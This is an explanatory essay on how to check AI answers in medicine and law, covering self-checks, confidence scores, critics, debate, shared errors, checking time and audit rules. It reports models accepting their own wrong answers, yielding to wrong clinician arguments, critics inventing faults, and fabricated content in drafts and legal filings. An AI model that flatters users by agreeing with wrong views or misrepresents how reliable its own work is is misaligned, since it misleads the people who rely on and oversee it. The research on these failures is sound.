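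They can also read the official leaflet for the medicine, which lists who shouldn't take it and which other medicines can interact with it. If the leaflet for their country contradicts the model, they should speak to a pharmacist or doctor before changing anything. If there is no contradiction, the leaflet is still only weak support for the answer, because it is written for patients in general and doesn't cover when this patient should restart.

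The patient should also check whether the model's questions covered signs of an emergency. Black stools, vomiting blood or fainting could mean another bleed, and a drooping face, a weak arm or slurred speech could mean a stroke. Anyone with these signs should call an ambulance instead of checking the answer. If the model's questions didn't cover them, the patient shouldn't rely on an answer that it is safe to wait.

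To check the restart date itself, the patient has to ask a clinician, preferably one who knows what caused the bleed. It is best to ask before mentioning the chatbot's ten days, because a doctor who sees that answer first may just go along with it. If the doctor independently suggests about the same date, the patient has a real second opinion.

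## Whether a second model can do the checking

Someone with no clinician or colleague to ask can have a model check the answer, either the model that wrote it or another one. This takes seconds. There are four main ways to do it.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What the person still has to judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asking again | The same question, with or without the first answer | A new answer or a verdict on the old one | Whether agreement means that the answer is right or that the model repeated a mistake |
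| Stated confidence | The answer and a request for a score | A number, usually from 0 to 100 | Whether the model's scores mean anything on this kind of question |
| A critic | The question, the answer and any records | A list of possible faults | Whether each fault is real, and whether the critic missed any |
| Debate | Two opposing answers, each defended by a model | Arguments and rebuttals | Which side is right |

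### Asking the same model again

The simplest method is to ask the question several times in separate conversations. If the model gives "day 10" in nine conversations out of ten, the answer is at least not random. If its answers range from day 7 to day 30, none of them is reliable.

In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) tested this by asking open models each clinical exam question ten times. When they compared right answers with wrong ones on questions from common specialties, two models trained to reason at length had been more consistent on the right answer in 84% and 86% of comparisons. On the same measure, the Chinese trainees scored about 61%, though on different questions. However, repetition exposes only errors that vary, and a model that has learned an outdated guideline may repeat it all ten times.

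Another option is to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is right. Wu, Yu and Zhou (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation of Large Language Models in Medical Question Answering*, tried an elaborate version of this with Llama 2, a model from 2023. The model explained its answer in steps and wrote a question to test each step. It then answered each question twice, first without seeing the step and then with it, and any contradictions counted against the original answer. Right answers scored better than wrong ones in only about 59% of comparisons.

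*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied self-checking in six small open models that interpret medical images. The models answered questions from five collections, including some about where an abnormality was on a scan. In a fresh conversation, each model then saw the image, the question and its own answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers.

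The models were especially likely to accept their own mistakes. When every model judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them, the odds of accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if the error was the model's own. Hiding the first answer and asking the question again didn't solve the problem, because 79% of the time the model misread the image in the same way and made the same error or a compatible one.

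Jin and colleagues propose a repair called MirageCheck, which rechecks answers that the model has accepted:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer.
2. It turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question. If one answer puts the fluid in the left lung and the other in the right, the question is which side the fluid is on.
3. In a fresh conversation, the model sees only the image and the neutral question, and records what it observes.
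4. The model compares this observation with both answers, without knowing which came first. The original answer stands only if the observation supports it.

The table gives averages from the paper's comparison of methods, where the plain self-check did slightly worse than in the main test. The second row is derived from that comparison's accuracy figures.

| | Plain self-check | Best earlier method | MirageCheck |
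| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers accepted | 73% | 59% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected | 16% | 26% | 38% |

The paper's abstract gives a false acceptance rate 14.6 percentage points lower than the best earlier method's, but these averages imply a difference of 19.4. Either way, much of the improvement comes from MirageCheck accepting fewer answers overall. On the d′ measure used for the trainees, the plain self-check scores about 0.38, almost the same as the trainees, and MirageCheck scores about 0.57. The gain is real but small for a method that rejects more than a third of right answers.

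Jin and colleagues also let the models revise their answers over five rounds, using their own verdicts as feedback. Accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% with the plain self-check and stayed at about 41% with the MirageCheck repair. The six models were small enough to run on a single good computer, and larger commercial models may check themselves more reliably.

### Asking a model to confirm your own view

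Doctors may also ask a model whether it agrees with them. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the model repeated the physician's diagnoses far more often when it answered second. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the physician is wrong.

Researchers tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 difficult published cases, first without and then with a clinician's notes. One set of notes included the right diagnosis. Another left it out and recommended next steps that an inexperienced clinician might choose, some of them dangerous. With both sets, the researchers told the models to do their own analysis.

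The misleading notes reduced the share of answers that included the right diagnosis by 5.4 percentage points on average. GPT-4o's share fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed. GPT-4o also repeated, at least once in 20 attempts, 78% of the recommendations that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11%. The good notes raised the share of answers with the right diagnosis by 20.4 points, partly because models copied the diagnosis from them.

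The researchers then argued with each model, for the right diagnosis if it had chosen a wrong one and for a plausible wrong diagnosis if it had chosen the right one.

| Model | Gave way to a right argument | Gave way to a wrong argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 with little or no reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with more reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |

When GPT-4o changes its answer to agree with a doctor, the doctor learns almost nothing, because it would have done so even if the doctor were wrong. GPT-5 with more reasoning is about four times as likely to accept a correct argument as an incorrect one, so a change in its answer is decent evidence that the doctor is right. But it also rejects nearly three-quarters of valid corrections, so its continued disagreement is only weak evidence that the doctor is wrong.

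Doctors can reduce the problem by asking for the model's view before giving their own. If they share theirs, adding that they aren't confident in it helps. In tests on three models, this recovered most or all of the lost diagnoses, though it didn't reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous recommendations. Lopez and colleagues also tried keeping only the recommendations that a model made in more than half of 20 attempts. Across all the models, this cut the repeated share of potentially fatal recommendations from 32% to 5% and kept 73% of the helpful ones.

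### How sure the model says it is

If a model's stated confidence were reliable, a doctor could check only the doubtful answers. Researchers call a model calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To measure this, they sort the answers into groups by confidence and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

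calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 95% confidence and gets 90% of them right, then gives 40 answers with 70% confidence and gets 60% of them right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points.

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked six commercial models 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest calibration error, at 6.0 points, followed by GPT-5 at 6.3. GPT-4o had the highest, at 12.7. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but only fifth in calibration, because it was overconfident. The average error also varied by subject, from 4.1 points for skin diseases to 14.1 for social and preventive medicine, so a model's stated confidence may be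 less reliable in public health than in dermatology.

A low calibration error doesn't make the scores useful. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which answers are wrong. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), a simple rescaling of two overconfident open models' confidence removed most of the calibration error, but the paper notes that this alone didn't show that the confidence was informative.

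*Performance of the Large Language Models*, a study using the Chinese nursing licence exam, shows how little a model's confidence scores can help in finding its errors. GPT-4o gave 71 wrong answers and rated its confidence at 8 or higher for 67 of them. It did the same for 165 of its 166 right answers. Rechecking only the five answers with lower scores would have caught only four of the 71 errors.

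*OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites several recent studies that also found that medical models' stated confidence is a poor indicator of whether they are right. It attributes this partly to training, which makes models more accurate but inflates their confidence. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) reports that two small models' stated confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones on medical image questions that required several steps of reasoning.

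A model can also decline to answer instead of guessing. Suppose two models each fail to give the right answer to 20 questions in 100. The first guesses on 60% of those 20 and gives 12 wrong answers, while the second guesses on 5% and gives one. A user of the second model has far fewer errors to catch but more often has to find the answer elsewhere.

### Using a critic

A critic is a model that looks for faults in an answer. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that critiques written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries, and McAleese and colleagues found the same for computer code in 2024. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the critics sometimes made up problems.

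The most relevant recent test is from medical physics. Medical physicists calculate the radiation dose for cancer treatment and check one another's work, because one mistake in setting up a machine can affect every patient treated on it. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested whether 12 models could check calculations by an imaginary colleague. Half of the calculations contained one planted error, and the models saw either the full working or only the final result.

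Five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, caught at least 96.7% of the errors and raised false alarms on at most 4% of the correct calculations. These rates are excellent, but most of the errors were large, and more than half changed the result by over 20%. The table shows how some of the models did when they saw only the result. The last column assumes that 1% of the calculations are wrong, which is closer to the real rate than 50%.

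| Model | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that would be real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99% | 4% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95% | 12% | 7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 97% | 25% | 4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 90% | 85% | 1% |

If a hospital had Claude Opus 5.5 check 1,000 calculations, ten of which were wrong, it would get about ten real alarms and 40 false ones. GPT-6.1 Sol raised no false alarms on 150 correct calculations, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2%, in which case only about a third of its alarms would be real.

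A false alarm can also introduce an error if a physicist accepts the model's correction. GPT-6 Luna raised 18 false alarms on results shown without working, and each time it proposed a wrong value to replace the correct one.

Nusrat then tested one mistake more closely. When the machine's calibration point and the tumour are at different distances from the radiation source, the calculation needs a correction, and leaving it out changes the result by 3% to 6.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 applied this correction in all 20 of its own calculations but accepted six of the 20 results that lacked it. GPT-6 Luna applied it in 17 of its 20 calculations but accepted at least 16 of the 20 worksheets that left it out, even though the worksheets showed every step.

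So a model that can produce the right answer won't necessarily reject a wrong one. For a calculation like this, a physicist would probably do better to have the model work out the result without seeing the colleague's and then compare the two numbers. This gives up the main advantage of checking, that it should take less work than producing an answer, but running a model costs little.

In a study by Elasky and colleagues of when a critic helps, a strong model wrote a program or solved a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. The critic helped the judge in three of five pairings. In those, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers than when it was given only the strong model's defense of its answer, and it rejected about as many right ones.

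In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge did much less of its own checking after reading the critic's opinion. Further rounds of argument between the author and the critic had no measurable effect, so a single critique gave most of the benefit. All the judges in this experiment were models, but a busy doctor could easily make the same mistake of treating a critique as a verdict instead of checking its claims.

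### Letting two models argue

In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and a person decides who is right. Researchers hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped judges more than hearing from a single adviser, and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges. In both experiments, the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, so some of the benefit may have come from the quotes.

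Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) removed this advantage in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Across several experiments, 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar scientific and technical developments. Each person chose which of two statements was true, then chose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers arranged for about half the people to start with a mistaken view of the general topic.

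The debate raised the share of right choices from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking to a single model that argued for one side didn't help (51.3% before and 48.8% after). But guessing would give 50%, and the percentages imply that only 92 people took part in the basic debate experiment, so the result doesn't clearly show that people did better than chance after the debate. Combining several people's votes, with more weight for the confident ones, brought the share to 65.3%.

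Debate was less reliable when the judges were models. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The test closest to medicine is *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19. With the help of a debate, people were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 78.5% for models told to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs.

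A debate over when our patient should restart would be harder to judge, because each side could cite a real source. The patient would learn why experts disagree, which is useful, but still wouldn't know when to restart.

### When both models make the same mistake

One objection to all these methods is that if checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing it, a model that can't be trusted to answer can't be trusted to check either. *LLM's Verification Problem* calls it circular to pair a "solution LLM" with a "verification LLM" on such tasks.

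The objection is too strong, because two unreliable checkers can be useful together if they make different mistakes. Suppose two models answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions and each gets ten wrong. The table shows how reliable their shared answers are, depending on how many errors they have in common.

| Errors both models make | Questions on which they agree | Share of agreed answers that are right | First model's errors exposed by disagreement |
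| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 82 | 98.8% | 9 |
| 3 | 86 | 96.5% | 7 |
| 6 | 92 | 93.5% | 4 |
| 10 | 100 | 90% | 0 |

If the errors are independent, the two models share one error on average, and their agreement is strong evidence that an answer is correct. As they share more errors, they agree more often, and their agreement becomes weaker evidence. In the last row, the second model always confirms the first, so the user is no better off than with one model.

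Real models are somewhere in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, which is a good reason to get a second opinion from a different company's model. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even across companies, so switching companies may help less as models improve. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with another type of model built to make judgements. The language models repeated nearly all of the other model's confident errors, even when given instructions meant to prevent those errors.

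Shared errors were a problem before language models. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of the same program failed together far more often than expected by chance, probably because some inputs were hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to measure how much a model's errors overlap with those of their own clinicians before adopting it. Measuring this takes many cases. In their example, even a clinician and a model with fully independent errors would pass the proposed test only 3% of the time with 1,000 cases, and 60% of the time with 20,000.

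Physicians and models seem to make fairly different mistakes. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, compared physicians with five models on 2,133 written cases. When a model left the right diagnosis off its list of five, an individual physician named it 30% to 38% of the time, although most of the models were more accurate than the average physician. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so physicians would probably supply the missing diagnosis in fewer cases now.

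A better reply to the circularity objection is that a doctor doesn't have to trust a critic that points to a fault the doctor can confirm, such as the missing clopidogrel. The critic's overall error rate doesn't matter as long as the doctor has time to check its false alarms.

This works less well for a patient, who may not be able to judge whether the clopidogrel matters. It also doesn't help when the critic finds nothing, because the doctor then has no specific claim to check. The doctor can rely on that result only if they know how often the critic misses faults in similar answers.

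## What checking costs and when to rely on an answer

Opening references, looking up doses and following up a critic's objections take time that the model was supposed to save. Whether a check is worth making depends on how long it takes, how many answers pass it and how much harm the missed errors do.

### How long experts take to review a model's work

For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, including some in health care. For a subset of 220 tasks, experts estimated that doing the work themselves takes 404 minutes on average. Other experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess a model's version, or 27% as long.

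That 27% is only roughly a checking ratio. The reviewers were ranking unlabelled pieces of work by models and people, so they had more to read than someone checking a single answer. But using the figure as a checking ratio assumes that they noticed every problem in the work.

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task and the experts took 404, so the model was about 90 times as fast. But reviewers preferred its version to the human one only 39% of the time. If an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing each version and redoes the other 61% from scratch, the average time per task is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes, which makes the expert only 1.12 times as fast as without the model. With GPT-4o, whose version reviewers preferred 12.5% of the time, the expert would have been slower than working alone.

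Redoing every losing version is a pessimistic assumption. When other experts looked at the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker. They rated about 29% of the losing versions as bad or worse, including about 3% as catastrophic. Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that experts would be 3.56 times as fast if they could fix every failure instantly. The true figure for GPT-5 is therefore between 1.12 and 3.56. Newer models fail less often, but even a perfect, instant model couldn't make these experts more than 3.7 times as fast if they still spent 109 minutes on each review.

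### Clinicians who edit a model's drafts

Several hospitals have timed clinicians who start from a model's draft of a message or note. These times include both checking the draft and correcting it.

Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, followed 52 physicians in San Diego who received AI drafts of replies to patients, along with 70 who didn't. With the drafts, physicians spent about 22% more time reading before they replied, presumably because they had two texts to read. They saved no significant time on the replies, which were 18% longer.

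*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result at a Dutch hospital. Clinicians who kept a reasonable amount of the draft took a median of 153 seconds per message, compared with 157 for those who wrote from scratch. Those who kept it wrote faster but spent longer reading first. Clinicians who started from the draft and then discarded nearly all of it took 171 seconds. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the messages may also have differed between groups.

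Drafts of longer documents have saved more time, though not always. In *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials*, clinicians took 18.5 minutes to rewrite a leaflet about jaw disorders and 5.1 minutes to review a model's version. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 21 eye doctors in Kyoto to edit a model's drafts or write from scratch, and 17 completed the study. Editing saved about a minute on discharge summaries, which took over seven minutes to write from scratch, but added almost a minute to short referral letters. Neither difference was statistically significant.

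*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median time to write a discharge note in a Seoul emergency department fell from 69.5 seconds to 32 when physicians worked from a language model's drafts. But the six physicians already knew the cases, because they had finished writing notes by hand for the same 50 patients an hour earlier. An audit of the drafts found one fabrication, a splint that nobody had applied. Five of the physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in.

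*Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* pools 17 studies that counted editing time and finds a clear overall reduction in documentation burden. But the results vary widely, and their pattern suggests that studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. Drafts from the newest models may need less editing. In Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues' *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians expected editing drafts from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to take much less effort than editing those from the hospital's existing system, but nobody timed the editing.

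None of this work closely resembles the blood-thinner question. A doctor who edits a note about a patient they have just seen can check most of it from memory, but they can't check a restart date that way. Lijo cites a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues that comes closer, because it scored physicians' clinical reasoning. Physicians who used AI took about two minutes longer per case and scored higher.

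### The break-even point

Suppose that producing an answer takes *P* minutes, checking the model's answer takes *V* minutes, and the doctor rejects a share *q* of the answers and redoes them from scratch. Every answer costs *V*, and the rejected ones cost another *P*, so the average time with the model is *V* + *qP*. This is less than *P* when:

*V*/*P* < 1 − *q*

Checking saves time if the time to check an answer, divided by the time to produce one, is less than the share of answers that pass.

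If *P* is 60 minutes and the doctor rejects 15% of the answers, a 20-minute check gives an average of 20 + 0.15 × 60 = 29 minutes, less than half the time of working alone. A 50-minute check gives an average of 59 minutes, which saves one minute. If the check takes longer than 51 minutes, the average is longer than working alone.

The same rule explains the results for OpenAI's models. Reviewing a model's work took 27% as long as doing the task, so a model could save time only if experts accepted more than about 27% of its work. Experts accepted more than that share of GPT-5's work, but not of GPT-4o's.

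The general doctor needs 90 minutes to answer the blood-thinner question without the model. If checking the model's answer took 30 minutes, with the same rejection rate, the doctor would spend an average of 43.5 minutes. But checking all seven parts of the answer took 91 minutes, which raises the average to 104.5 minutes, so this doctor would be faster without the model.

Right answers that the doctor rejects by mistake also count towards *q*, so an overly cautious doctor can end up saving no time. If most faults take a minute to fix, however, the doctor doesn't have to redo whole answers, so a longer check can still save time.

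### Comparing errors as well as time

A faster doctor who makes more mistakes is no bargain. Let *e* be the doctor's error rate when working alone, and *a* the share of all the model's answers that are wrong but pass the check. If the doctor makes the usual share of errors when redoing rejected answers, the final error rate is *a* + *qe*. The model reduces errors when:

*a* < (1 − *q*)*e*

Suppose the doctor again rejects 15 answers in 100 and accepts five wrong ones. If the doctor is wrong 10% of the time when working alone, using the model protects patients by reducing errors from 10 in 100 to 5 + 1.5 = 6.5. But if the doctor is wrong only 4% of the time, the same model and check harm patients by raising errors from 4 in 100 to 5.6.

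Doctors' own work also needs correcting, so judging the model against perfection ignores *e*. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revising accounts of patients' hospital stays changed 31.5% of the text when a model had written it and 44.8% when a physician had.

For the second doctor, the 20-minute check saves 31 minutes per question but results in 1.6 extra errors per 100 questions. Lijo suggests dividing the time saved by the extra errors per question to find how bad an error would have to be, in lost time, to cancel the benefit. Here that is 31 ÷ 0.016 ≈ 1,940 minutes, or about 32 hours. Fixing a clumsy sentence in a letter takes far less time than that, but a stroke is far worse than 32 lost hours, if it makes sense to measure a stroke in hours at all.

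Lijo applies this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task chosen because the AI was bad at it. Consultants with GPT-4 and some instruction in using it took 26.2 minutes, compared with 37.7 for those without it, but were right 60% of the time, compared with 84.5%. The AI was therefore worth using only if undoing a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

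### When to stop looking for errors

Lijo also works out how long a sensible person should keep checking. Suppose that an error, if there is one, takes five minutes on average to find and ten minutes to fix, and that missing it loses 600 minutes. The chance of finding an error in the first minute of checking is then roughly one-fifth of the error rate, and each error found saves 590 minutes. On average, that first minute saves more time than it takes only if the error rate is above 5 ÷ 590 ≈ 0.85%.

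Above that rate, the checker should continue until only 0.85% of answers still contain an error. In Lijo's model, this takes about 14 minutes per answer if the language model is wrong 15% of the time, and about three minutes if it is wrong 1.5% of the time. A better language model therefore saves the checker time, but just as many errors get through unless it is good enough that nobody needs to check it.

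Under these assumptions, overconfidence in the model loses more time than it saves. If the model is wrong 15% of the time and the checker believes the rate is 1.5%, they save about 12 minutes of checking and repair per answer but lose about 34 minutes overall, because more errors get through. The checker notices the saved time immediately, while the consequences of the errors come later and often fall on someone else.

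A clinic can safely skip checking only if it knows that the error rate is low enough. If it audits *n* answers and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.85% therefore takes about 350 consecutive error-free answers. If a missed error means 6,000 lost minutes instead of 600, checking is worthwhile at any error rate above about 0.08%, and the clinic needs about 3,600 error-free answers to justify skipping it. The audited answers have to be to the same kind of question, so a good record on sore throats wouldn't justify skipping the check on anticoagulants.

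### Four policies

A doctor can accept the model's answer, spot-check it, audit it in full, or answer the question independently and then compare. The table uses invented figures for 100 questions. It assumes that the model and the doctor are each right 90% of the time, and that the doctor takes 60 minutes to answer a question and redoes any answer they reject.

| Policy | What the doctor does | Time per question | Wrong answers used |
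| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept | Uses the answer as it stands | 0 minutes | 10 |
| Spot-check | Spends 10 minutes on the dose and other dangerous details, and catches four of the ten wrong answers | 12 minutes | 6.4 |
| Audit in full | Spends 45 minutes on every part, catches eight wrong answers and rejects five right ones | 53 minutes | 3.3 |
| Answer independently, then compare | Spends 60 minutes answering and 30 on each disagreement, and settles nine in ten of those correctly | 66 minutes | 2.1 |

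Without the model, the doctor would spend 60 minutes per question and get ten wrong. The spot-check takes about six hours of the doctor's time for each error it prevents. Moving from a spot-check to a full audit takes about 22 more hours for each additional error prevented. That extra time may be reasonable for a decision about an anticoagulant, but not for choosing which leaflet to hand out.

Answering independently takes the longest but makes agreement very strong evidence. Suppose there are four equally likely wrong answers to each question, and the doctor's errors are independent of the model's. Both will be right on 81 questions in 100 and both wrong on one. When both are wrong, they will choose the same wrong answer a quarter of the time. They therefore agree on 81.25 questions, and the share of those on which they are right is:

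81 ÷ 81.25 ≈ 99.7%

The doctor's and the model's errors are often not independent, as with two models. Both may have learned the same outdated guideline or be working from the same incomplete medication list. If they give the same wrong answer to five of the 100 questions, and their other errors are independent, the answers they agree on are right only about 94% of the time.

### How rare errors look in a working clinic

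Few studies have counted a model's errors in routine care. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) did so at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Clinicians could press a button to send a patient's notes, without identifying details, to GPT-4o for advice. They did this in almost half of their 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024. Physicians later reviewed 1,469 of the responses.

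They found fabricated or inaccurate content in 50 responses, or 3.4%. In one, the model read "FGC" as female genital circumcision, when the clinician meant "fair general condition". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, though that is expected at Nairobi's altitude.

More responses, 115 (7.8%), contained advice that the reviewers considered potentially harmful, and clinicians fully or partly followed it in 67 cases. Agweyu and colleagues report that clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found that the model's advice had often supported a mistake already in the clinician's notes. This may explain the difference, because a clinician could "follow" such advice by changing nothing. Follow-up reviews found no patients who came to harm as a result.

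At a rate of 3.4%, about one response in 29 would be fabricated or inaccurate. If each check took five minutes, a clinician would spend nearly two and a half hours checking for every such response, or nearly five hours for each one they caught if they missed half. After 20 checks in a row without finding an error, most people would start to hurry. Psychologists also find that people miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect. This is another reason to expect clinicians to miss more errors at work than in the tests described earlier.

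Lijo tested how telling an AI reviewer what error rate to expect affected its checking of financial briefs. The reviewer could look up each of the nine figures in a brief, and 30% of the briefs it received contained an error. When Lijo told it the true rate, it let no wrong figures through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. It corrected every error its lookups exposed, so the errors it missed were all in figures it hadn't looked up. People may behave differently, but a doctor who has heard that a model is nearly always right has the same reason not to check.

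### Fake citations in court

People may skip a check even when it is easy. In law, anyone can check whether a cited case exists by typing the citation into a free website. Yet Damien Charlotin, who keeps a database of court cases involving material made up by AI, had identified 2,334 by late November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Masnick (2026) describes lawyers who were caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases.

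Charlotin doesn't think this is a major problem, given how few cases there are. The number has also fallen this year, from 462 in the first quarter to 376 in the third, which he attributes largely to better AI. His database covers only cases that led to a court decision, so it leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed. Even so, it records hundreds of professionals who skipped a check that takes about a minute, though they risked public embarrassment and fines.

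The errors that remain will take longer to find. As Hicks explains, a lookup can't show whether a real case supports the point a lawyer cites it for, so someone has to read the case carefully. Finding out whether a later court overturned it usually takes a paid service. Only a lawyer who knows the client can tell that a brief has conceded a point the client should have contested. Similarly, checking the dose in the model's medical answer took three minutes, while looking for omissions took 30.

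The legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj argues that lawyers face a "verification-value paradox". They have a duty not to mislead the court, so they must verify whatever the AI produces. The more work they give it, the more they have to check, and the net benefit is often negligible. An executive at a medical AI company made the same complaint about summaries of patients' records, telling MDedge's *AI in Medicine* that having to verify them constantly "defeats the purpose".

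By the break-even rule, this is true only when checking takes nearly as long as doing the work. It may well be true of a summary, since you have to read the whole record to be sure nothing was left out. It isn't true when a model finds a useful precedent that the lawyer would have taken days to find, because reading one case takes an hour.

### Who has to check

Professional rules generally make the person who uses the AI responsible for its output. In 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license US doctors, adopted a policy that doctors who use AI remain responsible for their decisions. A Texas law that took effect in September 2025 requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates. California requires clinics to label AI-written messages about a patient's health unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed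 them. Courts are adopting similar rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new requirement to verify that the legal authorities in a filing exist and are cited accurately.

These rules do more to establish who is to blame than to ensure a careful check. Clinicians at the Dutch hospital had to open a draft for review before they could send it, but they could still send it without reading it properly. In San Diego, the software by default added a standard statement to each message that used a draft, saying that the doctor had reviewed and edited it. The statement would have appeared above the doctor's name even if they had barely glanced at the text.

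Employers may also give doctors too little time for the checks that the rules assume. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* describes an economic model by Christian Catalini and colleagues in which competition pushes companies to use AI's work before anyone has fully checked it. Catalini also worries about who will do the checking in future, because people learn to judge work by doing it, and AI is taking over the junior jobs where they used to learn. A medical trainee who has only approved a model's treatment plans may be a poor judge of them.

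### Asking for an answer that is easy to check

The person asking can sometimes make an answer easier to check. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, recommends asking a model for both an answer and a way to verify it. Programmers already do this when they ask for a program and a set of tests.

For the blood-thinner question, a doctor could ask the model to:

- copy out the dosing rule, name the country it applies to, and list the patient's figures next to it
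- quote the passage that supports each claim and say where it is in the source
- name the facts about the patient that would change the advice
- separate what guidelines recommend from what the model has inferred.

Lijo's model shows why this could help so much. If the language model is wrong 15% of the time and a checker needs two and a half minutes to find an error instead of five, the best checking time falls from 14 minutes to nine. The share of answers with a missed error also halves, from 0.85% to 0.42%. A more accurate language model would save time but wouldn't reduce missed errors.

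But a model that chooses what to show the checker can also steer them away from its mistakes. Cunningham imagines documents that come with a checklist, on which several models have confirmed that the facts are accurate and the argument is consistent. If those models shared a blind spot, their agreement would be weak evidence. It is safer to use the model's material to find outside evidence, such as the drug's label or the patient's records. Even then, checking the quotations and figures won't show what the answer left out.

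Making an answer checkable can also take a lot of work. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) describes researchers using language models to settle a question about a machine-learning method after it had been open for nearly 15 years. About half of the total time went on constructing and refining the counterexample that settled it, much of it on turning the first version into a statement that a computer could check. During verification, the models' responses alone took 12.5 hours. The researchers still thought this was far less work than finding the proof themselves, but concluded that AI had mostly shifted their effort from producing arguments to verifying them.

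### When nobody is available to check

Sometimes the realistic alternative to an unchecked answer is a guess, a long wait or no care at all, rather than an expert's answer. The Kenyan clinics rely mainly on clinical officers, who are non-physicians licensed to diagnose and prescribe. Reviewers had safety concerns about 37% of the notes these clinicians wrote before seeing the model's advice, and 9% of the notes raised a risk of severe or life-threatening harm. Potentially harmful advice appeared in 7.8% of the model's responses.

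The two figures suggest that patients would often have been safer if clinicians had followed the advice more readily, though they aren't strictly comparable, because the model had the clinician's notes and only the clinician had examined the patient. In 362 consultations, the model offered helpful guidance but the clinician changed nothing. Each response cost about half a US cent. The study had no comparison group, and a controlled trial was still under way when the study was published.

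The NOHARM results support the same conclusion, since following even the worst system was less dangerous than doing nothing. But people usually have other options. In the British study of the public, people with a chatbot chose no better course of action than people who mostly used search engines and the NHS website. So someone with access to a good official website may gain little from relying on a chatbot.

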